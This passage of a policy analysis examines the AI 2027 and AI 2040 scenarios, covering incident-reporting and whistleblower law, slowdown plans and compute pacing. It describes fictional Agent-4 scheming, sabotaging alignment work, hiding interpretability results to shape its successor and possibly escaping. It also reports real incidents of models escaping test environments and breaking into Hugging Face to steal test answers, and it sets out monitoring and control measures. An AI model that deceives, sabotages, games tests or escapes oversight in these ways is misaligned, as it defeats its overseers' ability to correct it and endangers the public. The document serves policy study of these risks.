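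Under California's rule, OpenBrain could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident, because it had only circumstantial evidence. That would be harder in New York, where a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough. New York's shorter deadline also suits a takeoff better. At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain could do algorithmic research that would take about two years at the normal pace within California's 15 days, compared with five months' worth within New York's 72 hours.

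SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This might cover OpenBrain's August assurances to the President, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A more important exception is that the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. By February 2027, OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department has extra security requirements. If that contract forbade the company to tell state officials about its models, it would take precedence over the law.

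California law would give the whistleblower limited protection. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include OpenBrain's alignment researchers. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The new protections don't include reports to newspapers, so they wouldn't cover the leak in AI 2027. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on its investigation.

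Late amendments weakened these protections by narrowing who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The California Legislature's analysis confirms that the amendments removed contractors. Other employees keep whatever rights they have under California's general whistleblower law. But Toner and colleagues observe that most existing protections concern illegal conduct, and a company may be doing something very dangerous but legal.

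Under SB 53, a worried researcher could lawfully take the memo to the attorney general, who could then pass it to the governor or the federal government. That would be an important improvement on the scenario, but it would still be up to officials to act before the next model arrived, with no public backlash to push them.

### What could outsiders look for?

In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They disagreed about whether automating AI research would lead to rapid acceleration or an early plateau, but broadly agreed that an explosive takeoff was possible and that governments should prepare for it. The CSET report by Toner and colleagues describes a "major strategic surprise" much like the one in AI 2027, in which research speeds up enormously in secret and few effects are visible until the resulting systems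 start operating outside the company. Thomas Larsen co-wrote both AI 2027 and the CSET report.

The report suggests signs that companies could disclose to reduce the risk of surprise. One is the gap between the best model a company uses for its own research and the best it has released. The report rates this as relatively easy to collect now, but gives higher priority to measurements of how fast training methods are improving and to researchers' impressions. Other signs include how large a task the staff hand to AIs, how often people check the work, and how much of the computing budget goes to experiments that AIs designed.

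The gap between internal and public models would be the most direct test of the secrecy that AI 2027 describes, but it can be misleading. A company might hold a model back for six months to help build the next one, or because safety tests are taking a long time. Another company might release each model after a few weeks and still be speeding up its research quickly. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover how a company is using a model internally as well as how long it has had it.

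Evidence on full automation may also come late. Benchmarks can give early warning about coding and running experiments, but when the report came out, its authors knew of none that tested setting a research direction or managing a research programme, the last skills an AI needs. Signs from inside companies reflect real work but tend to appear after the fact. For example, hiring patterns may change only after AIs have sidelined the staff.

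The workshop didn't settle whether disclosure should be compulsory. Companies have reasons to share selectively, because the details may help competitors and good news about automation attracts investors. But some participants with government experience said companies were quite willing to tell agencies things informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. The report suggests giving the government detailed information and the public a more general account.

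OpenBrain's behaviour is a good reason not to rely on informal briefings alone. It briefs officials early and often but still tells the President that its models are obedient. A useful reporting duty would require the company to pass on its researchers' dissent along with its own conclusions.

### Which secrecy assumptions have held up?

AI 2027 correctly predicted that companies would use their best models for research before releasing them. Toner and colleagues confirmed this with people at the companies. One employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models.

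The scenario's portrayal of an uninformed public looks less accurate. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published data on their progress, and the AI 2027 team could use METR's report to revise its forecast. At the equivalent stage in the scenario, the public has no comparable evidence.

Still, these disclosures are voluntary, and the companies chose the terms. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking what caused its speed-up. A company could stop publishing such data if it decided that the data helped rivals, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifically requires companies to report the pace of their research.

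Warnings about dangerous behaviour have also reached officials without a leaked memo. A Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other organisations' platforms. Victims outside the company may notice incidents like these. Agent-4's sabotage happens entirely within OpenBrain, so it would be much easier to keep secret.

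SB 53 may not require a report even when an incident has an outside victim. If a model breaks into someone else's database without hurting anyone or causing a catastrophe, the company must report it only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the database belongs to a foreign government, the law doesn't require the company to inform that government. Singer and colleagues expect many countries to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and they urge California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

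California may close some of these gaps. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that would widen incident reporting and require independent testing while a company is still training and developing a model. They would also make automated AI research more transparent and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. If California adopts them, the state could learn about a model like Agent-2 before its release and limit what the company does with it.

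## What happens in AI 2027 when the company slows down?

In AI 2027, no regulator limits how OpenBrain uses its models in-house. After the leak in October 2027, the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and government officials, has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

### The arguments over Agent-4

The researchers who want to stop using Agent-4 can't prove that it is misaligned, but they have the suspicious test results and the alarms from their probes. They have also trained other models to have bad goals and found that OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect or remove such goals, so Agent-4 could be scheming without anyone knowing. They tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it further carries a serious chance of an AI takeover.

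In AI 2027, less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say that the probes give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching it. They also argue that if OpenBrain slows down, America will lose its two-month lead over DeepCent unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

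The reassurance about monitoring is weak because Agent-4 is much more capable than Agent-3 and already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. The worry about China is harder to dismiss because, by October, Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 70 times faster, so two months of work equals almost 12 years at the ordinary pace. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned in July 2026 that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

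The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The evidence is the same in both, so the outcome depends on two members' votes. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down partly to the members' own fears and partly to immense public pressure.

### If the committee votes to continue

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that get rid of the warning signs without solving the problem. About ten alignment researchers, helped by Agent-3, try to check the work of 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think 60 times as fast as people. In November Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 reaches superintelligence in December and gradually wins the trust of the company and the government. American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030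 because people are in the way of its factories.

In a response to AI 2027, Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would build its own replacement so readily. It might worry about Agent-5's goals, much as people worry about Agent-4's, and wait until it was sure of them. AI 2027 has Agent-4 solve that problem in about a month, while people and weaker AIs in the slowdown ending need about three months to solve their version of it.

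### Shutting down Agent-4

OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately after the vote, because the faction that wants to race is still strong. It first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, so they have to send each other messages in English. Weaker models read all these messages and look for lies. The alignment team then uses the lies they find to train a lie detector.

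OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The enlarged team isolates earlier versions of Agent-4 and questions each of them about its research. The copies can't coordinate their stories and contradict each other. The team learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, and had hidden this so that it could use the knowledge to pass its own goals on to its successor.

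OpenBrain's leaders wait for proof of Agent-4's wrongdoing before they shut it down and go back to Agent-3 and other older models. AI 2027 says in a note that most people would have needed far less evidence. The vote to slow down matters because it gives the researchers the time and staff to find that proof. In the race ending, Agent-4 does the same things, but nobody finds out.

### A weaker model that people can read

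OpenBrain builds the replacement, Safer-1, from the same pretrained model as Agent-2 and has it reason in English rather than in internal numbers. It also avoids training Safer-1 to make its written thoughts look good, because that would make them less useful as evidence. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, down from the 25 OpenBrain reached in August. This effectively sets OpenBrain back about two months, the length of its lead over DeepCent.

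Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's. But people can follow its reasoning, so they would notice any substantial plotting. Researchers can also use it to test new training methods. They change the training, read the new model's thoughts to see which of the intended goals it has adopted, and try again. After producing many misaligned models, they have Safer-2 by January 2028, which the AI Futures Project describes as aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

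According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, the first of the safer models, even though Agent-4 had been sabotaging alignment work. The company does this because research now moves too fast for people to keep up alone, and because it thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

### Winning back the lead

When OpenBrain slows down in AI 2027, it uses its two-month lead to work on safety, and DeepCent catches up by December. Aschenbrenner had argued that a lead of only two months would leave America no time to spare for safety.

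The President tries to regain the lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. The competitors' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. American companies have 70% in total, but the remaining 20% is scattered among small clusters, in critical use, or too hard to secure.

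The extra chips don't make up for the weaker model at first. Even if research sped up in proportion to compute, 2.5 times as many chips would not offset a multiplier 3.5 times lower. The extra chips help more once Safer-2 has regained the lost capability.

In February 2028 Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, while DeepCent's best model has 150. OpenBrain can do in 30 days what takes DeepCent 40, so its lead grows by ten days a month. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them also slow Chinese progress by 40%. If the figure of 150 doesn't include that reduction, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90, and OpenBrain's lead grows by more than a month every month.

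By February, Safer-3 has set out the options of holding back, racing or making a deal, and the President has chosen to race again. In April, some alignment researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain lets Safer-4 continue designing its successors, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

DeepCent never slows down. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it can't stop without falling further behind. It picks a quick alignment method that seems to work but fails. OpenBrain's caution therefore doesn't prevent a misaligned superintelligence in China. The two countries avoid a war because their AIs make a deal, with the stronger American one getting the better terms.

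### How slow is the slowdown?

| Model | Date | Progress multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic research per month | Can people read its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | October 2027 | 70 | 5.8 years | No | No |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | 1.7 years | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | about 70 | about 5.8 years | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | 16.7 years | No, but Safer-2 can | Researchers think so |
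| Safer-4 | April 2028 | – | – | No | Researchers disagree |

Even with Safer-1, its slowest model, OpenBrain can do 20 months of ordinary algorithmic research in a month. From the start of November to the start of April, it has two months at a multiplier of 20, one at about 70 and two at 200, which adds up to 510 months, or more than 42 years, of ordinary research. The total could be higher, because the multipliers keep rising between models, or lower, because some of the AIs work on alignment instead.

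In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, six months after the vote, compared with two months in the race ending. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, which assumes no slowdown, also has a median date of April 2028, and its uncertainty is far larger than the four-month delay.

The vote therefore affects what kind of AI OpenBrain builds and who controls it much more than when OpenBrain builds it. OpenBrain spends about three months working with models that people can understand, and in that time finds a training method that gives models the intended goals. It then returns to models that people can't understand and relies on each one to check the next.

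### What has to go right

The AI Futures Project wrote the slowdown ending to show what would most likely leave humans in control, rather than what would most likely happen. It calls its alignment assumptions optimistic and says the ending depends on luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", among other things. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, although most people it has talked to at leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown.

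Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, is more critical. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Harms praises the scenario but finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Harms considers that ending even less realistic than the AI 2027 team does and thinks readers should treat it as an exercise in hope.

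The slowdown first requires someone to catch Agent-4. The AI Futures Project thinks it very plausible that nobody would, since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research. Harms argues that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, seen that a committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centre as a precaution. In the scenario it stays there because the risk of someone noticing an escape outweighs the benefits. That is a reasonable guess if Agent-4 expects to keep its position, but less reasonable once a shutdown is a real possibility.

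The people in charge then have to act. Harms doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, and expects them to treat it as a management problem that calls for better oversight. This objection is only partly convincing, because the committee in the story is also responding to a public backlash, so its members don't all have to accept the technical argument.

The MIRI post also predicted that when AI agents lied to their operators or tried to escape, almost only alignment researchers would care. The reaction was broader in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that this seems to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies, which wanted the government to step in. This reaction makes the backlash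 in AI 2027 easier to believe, though it doesn't show that leaders would give up a lead over China.

OpenBrain also needs a comfortable lead over its American competitors. They are several months behind, so it can give up two months of progress without losing to them. Harms calls this "very wrong" because the leading American companies are close together, and Gatlen also expects several of them to remain in contention. Experts cited by Fortune say that no company can credibly slow down alone without risking its position to less cautious rivals. If OpenBrain's nearest competitor were only weeks behind, the government would have to merge the companies, or hold them all to the same rules, before OpenBrain slowed down rather than a month afterwards.

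The merger goes smoothly because the competitors' leaders don't sue and accept nominal payments for their compute. The AI Futures Project concedes that if they resisted, the merger would be a political and legal nightmare. Axios calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, so investors would have strong reasons to fight a cheap sale.

The slowdown ending's most doubtful assumption is that OpenBrain can solve alignment in about three months. The AI Futures Project says this work would take hundreds of top researchers many years without AI. If that means five years, AI has to make alignment research 20 times faster. Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by the same factor. If AI made alignment research only five times faster, the work would take a year, and DeepCent would be far ahead by then.

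Alignment research will probably speed up less than other AI research. Researchers can tell from scores whether a training algorithm is better, but they have to judge whether an alignment method works or merely seems to, and they can't fully trust the AIs to judge for them. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, partly because it has had much less training in alignment work.

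Harms raises a related problem with how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. The researchers keep changing the training until the model's thoughts look right. Even if they never train on the thoughts directly, this still selects for models that seem safe. A model might pass because it is aligned or because its written reasoning is misleading, and the more versions OpenBrain tries, the more likely one is to pass for the wrong reason. The ending would be more convincing if OpenBrain set aside some tests that it never used to choose between versions.

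The slowdown ending requires five steps to succeed: catching Agent-4, a vote to slow down, a successful merger, a solution to alignment and a recovered lead. Together they can be unlikely even if each is fairly likely. If each step had a 70% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had worked, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The 70% is only an illustration, and the world could avoid disaster in other ways.

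In *LessDoom*, Sergey questions the decision to give AI 2027 two endings, despite the team's disclaimers. The format does make the vote look more decisive than it is. Everyone dies after one vote and humanity survives after the other, so a reader could easily conclude that voting to slow down solves most of the problem. But in the scenario, a vote to slow down could still lead to disaster if the researchers needed a few more months.

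### Who controls Safer-4?

The merger puts the world's most capable AI under the control of an enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. A few people in the new leadership fantasise about taking over the world. Solving alignment could make a takeover easier, because an army of obedient AIs would follow illegitimate orders that human soldiers might refuse.

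The committee adopts some safeguards. The full committee has to approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs, so no member can secretly get superhuman help in plotting against the others. People can also read the models' reasoning, so they could spot signs that a model was secretly loyal to one person. That protection weakens with Safer-3, whose reasoning only other AIs can follow.

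These rules do more to protect committee members from each other than to protect the public from the committee. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. The committee keeps that year's presidential election mostly fair by giving both parties the same help from AI, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go public. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions the committee without giving details. By 2030 AIs have orchestrated a bloodless coup in China, followed by elections, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control.

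The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, which could demand control of the AIs and eventually return it to the public. Or the committee might purge those members and stay in power indefinitely. The AI Futures Project finds both outcomes plausible and thinks the members would probably have settled the question among themselves in 2028, before outsiders could tell. Harms agrees that the division of power could go very badly even if everything else goes well.

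The team's later plan, AI 2040, would instead spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

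## How would the slowdown in AI 2040 work?

AI 2040 gives the whole world about ten years to learn how to align AI models, compared with the roughly three months OpenBrain has in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. After AI 2027, the AI Futures Project spent most of a year working out what governments should do instead, and it calls the resulting proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of".

AI 2040 recommends carrying out its plan, but the effects it describes on the economy and on alignment research are predictions, not recommendations, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary written for a Japanese consultancy.

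Without the plan, the story's AI companies automate their research in 2030. An automated coder arrives early that year and makes research on AI software 5 times as fast as in 2026. A superhuman AI researcher raises this to 25 times by the middle of the year, and a superintelligent AI researcher raises it to 2,000 times by late 2030. Superintelligence arrives in 2030 according to the announcement, but in early 2031 according to the detailed timeline.

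### From an election to a training pause

In the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. A series of alarming AI advances convinces the government that it has lost control of events. Its analysts still warn that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it.

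In AI 2040, the US president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie. America gives up its lead as part of the deal, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal only once America was sure to win.

The first year's rules are crude so that each side can check them quickly. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training runs stop. Companies may keep running the models they already have, on chips fitted with devices that detect training. By the end of the year most of the world has joined the agreement, now called the Consortium.

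### What companies may do from 2030

Research restarts in 2030 under four principles, which Hamamoto lists as buying time, total research transparency, spreading AI broadly and reversibility.

To gain time, the Consortium limits how capable new models may be. As Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them, but in monitored data centres and within the limit. The United States and China raise the limit together, at the same rate. Regulators want a safety case for each increase, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. AIs may still help with research, but the deal forbids letting them drive a rapid takeoff.

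The Consortium also steers companies towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, which drive nearly all the acceleration in AI 2027. AI 2040 aims for most progress to come from compute instead, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall an algorithm once it leaks.

AI 2040's figures imply that the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents (an H100 is a powerful Nvidia AI chip) when the deal starts and 60 billion in 2034. That is about a 200-fold increase, or roughly threefold a year, which is close to the half an order of magnitude a year that Aschenbrenner considered normal for compute. If algorithms did not improve, effective compute would also grow about threefold a year, rather than the tenfold he counted as ordinary progress.

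The transparency rule makes almost all AI research public, including how companies train their leading models, but keeps customers' conversations private. Rival companies and outside auditors could then warn about dangerous methods, and a company would struggle to build secret loyalties into a model. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, the public never learns what instructions the Oversight Committee has given the AI it talks to.

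Public methods and a common ceiling also allow dozens of companies in many countries to reach the frontier. The agreement gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. That 45% goes mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories, so AI spreads much further than in AI 2027, but still very unevenly.

Reversibility concerns the chips that build up while the deal is in force. If the deal collapsed in 2034, a renewed race would start with about 200 times the compute that the countries had in 2029. AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other country's military can easily reach them. If either side tried to seize the other's chips, the owner would destroy them first. A September summary for policymakers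 refers more simply to self-destruct switches.

### Five years at expert level

AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field in 2035, and the Consortium stops raising the ceiling on AI capabilities. AI 2040 sets the ceiling at this level on the view that people can still control such AIs without fully trusting them.

Alexander describes the precautions, which would not be enough to contain a superintelligence. The AIs run in data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that copying their weights over the network would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report suspicious behaviour to people. Developers keep chains of thought readable because, without a race, they gain little by switching to a faster but opaque method. Testers also build deliberately misaligned models to see whether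 the models can break out.

During the pause, the AIs work on alignment, but they first have to become trustworthy enough to do that research honestly. Even with years available, safety arguments based on control start to reach their limits. The chapters for 2038 and 2039 describe alignment becoming a science and people beginning to trust AIs.

By 2040 the best AIs are aligned to values that anyone can inspect, and power over them is much more widely shared than in 2026. Regulators then gradually loosen the limits. People hand over institutions and equipment to AIs until they could no longer shut everything down, and careful progress to superintelligence begins. In Alexander's account, human leaders such as the US President and China's paramount leader still make policy, but if one of them ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, an aligned AI could refuse.

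The handover depends on confidence in the AIs rather than on the date. Alexander says the story moves to superintelligence soon afterwards for narrative reasons, and that if the AIs asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

### Slow, by the standards of a takeoff

Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The slowdown in AI 2040 delays superintelligence by almost ten years, whereas the vote to slow down in AI 2027 delays it by four months compared with the race ending.

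AI 2040 estimates that companies would devote about 200 researcher-years and 500,000 H100-equivalent-years to safety if they raced, compared with a million researcher-years and 100 billion H100-equivalent-years with the added time under the plan. That is 5,000 times the labour and 200,000 times the compute. Much of the extra compute comes from the boom in chip production, since 100 billion H100-equivalent-years is less than two years' use of all the chips the world has in 2034.

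Even with the slowdown, daily life would change faster than it ever has. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In 2032 the scenario's economy grows by about 50%, which would take nearly 14 years at the usual US rate of 3% a year. AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by economic value that year and 85% by 2035. The share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

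In AI 2040, Americans live on a citizen's dividend funded by fees on compute and robots. It starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, at 2025 prices. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the American payment rises from about 38 times theirs to about 111 times. AI 2040 calls this gap a concession to political reality.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario has an economy growing 50% in one year. He also questions whether people would accept so few jobs. AI 2040 acknowledges that its figures are uncertain, and the case for a slowdown doesn't depend on them. But the promise of enormous wealth is one of its main arguments that voters and governments would stay with the plan, so slower growth would make their support harder to keep.

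### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040 also describes other plans the United States could follow in 2029. In a supplement, Lifland estimates how each plan would turn out if the country attempted it from the start of that year. The last column gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coder to AI capable of a takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
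|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a verified international deal | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

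Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. If a great future requires avoiding a misaligned takeover, the estimates imply that a world that avoids one has a 58% chance of a great future under Plan A and a 40% chance under Plan D. So most of Plan A's estimated advantage comes from keeping control of the AIs, and the rest comes from what people do with them afterwards.

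AI 2040 refers readers to AI 2027's race ending for Plan D and to its slowdown ending for Plan C. It calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months is too little time for small, hurried safety teams. Among the authors, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

Plan B starts with the president merging the main American AI companies into one project. The rivalry with China then escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to the AIs and moving towards war. AI 2040 says a well-run Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but warns that a government might carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

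Plan S halts frontier development indefinitely. Companies keep running existing models, but the Consortium bans research into better algorithms, and progress becomes at least ten times slower. AI 2040 gives no separate odds for Plan S but says it might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who lack expertise would be less likely to get it wrong. The authors still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse "within a decade or so", and alignment researchers would have made less progress by then without more capable AIs to study and use.

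### Would it hold for a decade?

The same objection applies to Plan A, which has to last eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers the plan's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the two countries let the last one expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the Consortium should go as fast as safety allows and finish within a decade or two.

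AI 2040 argues that Plan A produces safety research throughout, so a late collapse would leave the world better prepared than a shutdown would. That is a good argument if the deal lasts until the late 2030s. If the deal fails in 2034, the companies will have AIs close to expert level, many more chips, and few of the results expected from the long pause. Plan A would then be safer than a shutdown only if the two countries actually destroyed the new chips. Destroying them still would not erase what researchers had learned about training.

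Publishing the research makes this harder, because a government or company that hid some chips could use every published method without doing the research itself. The team calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. A major algorithmic discovery could shorten that time, and Alexander warns that no such deal can work if dangerous AI can ever be trained on ordinary academic hardware.

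The plan discourages companies from looking for these discoveries, because a company that has to publish a better algorithm pays for the research but shares the benefit with all its competitors. But governments and academics may have other reasons to look, and AI researchers have long published useful ideas. Some critics would therefore restrict publication, as governments do with weapons research. One author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases, though he was open to stricter rules if there were support for them.

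Openness gives rule-breakers better methods, but secrecy would give the American and Chinese governments more reason to distrust each other. If they alone knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret and suspect the other of doing so. The case for openness is strongest if progress depends mostly on huge amounts of compute. A single breakthrough that removed this dependence would undermine that case.

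People could also fail to act on what they see. AI 2040 lists ways the plan might go wrong, including regulators who defer to companies and officials who approve safety cases because they want to succeed. Its FAQ says that even a good implementation would carry "significant existential risk". Its authors individually give Plan A a 70% to 81% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover.

Other critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon, so they see no reason to make sacrifices to slow AI down. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats this as the loudest objection. It quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible and sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people who don't. Alexander accepts that he is wrong about everything if AI brings only modest innovations by the 2040s.

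### Domestic rules before a treaty

In the story, international cooperation comes before serious domestic regulation. The team reconsidered that order within a month. On July 28, 2026, staff of competing AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,000 employee signatures. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

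AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which followed on August 5, tentatively proposes four ways to limit what companies do in-house.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle, so no automated researchers could run in-house. Companies might stockpile training data before the pause, and people could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

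A longer-lasting rule would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Only 5% would be left for making AI more capable, though the team assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses 31% of its compute just to run automated researchers and their experiments. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly.

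Auditors inside the companies would check how the companies used their chips. Companies would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let them use the share of chips meant for customers for research. Publishing safety research, with limited exceptions, would spare auditors from deciding which projects really concern safety.

Alternatively, the government could let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If Agent-3 had finished training in March 2027, OpenBrain could not have used it for research until December, the month superintelligence arrives in the race ending. Customers would probably get each model before the company's own researchers, which would reverse the secrecy in AI 2027. The rule would have little effect if progress were slow but a large effect in a fast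 takeoff. Fixed compute shares gain most of their time at lower levels of capability, which is the opposite of what the team wants.

The fourth proposal limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. Companies could keep using AI for research if they had made it safe enough. The team derives its 1% from an illustrative case with three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a total risk of about 40%. Three companies each running a 1% risk for 18 months would produce

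1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the government would have to tighten the limit if it made the takeoff longer. The team admits that even 1% is enormously high, and that companies would press assessors hard to give low estimates.

A country acting alone can gain only limited time. The team puts America's lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China relies partly on copying their models and methods. In August, team members disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately, but all supported starting it around when an automated coder arrives.

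Lifland and colleagues reported that by November the team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the deal in AI 2040, unless someone deliberately slowed down. On December 1, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by talks with China on Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down, as in Plan B.

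Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he proposed a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In his reply, Lifland welcomed the idea but said he wants a longer wait. The team's modelling suggests that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

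Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout a takeoff would cause delays of about two and four weeks. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

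## Could a slowdown of AI research be checked?

A company can speed up its research without releasing anything, so a limit on internal research, such as Amodei's waiting period, holds only if someone outside the company can tell what it is running on its chips. Checking is harder between countries, because each government has to consider that the other may be helping its companies cheat.

### AI 2027's four options

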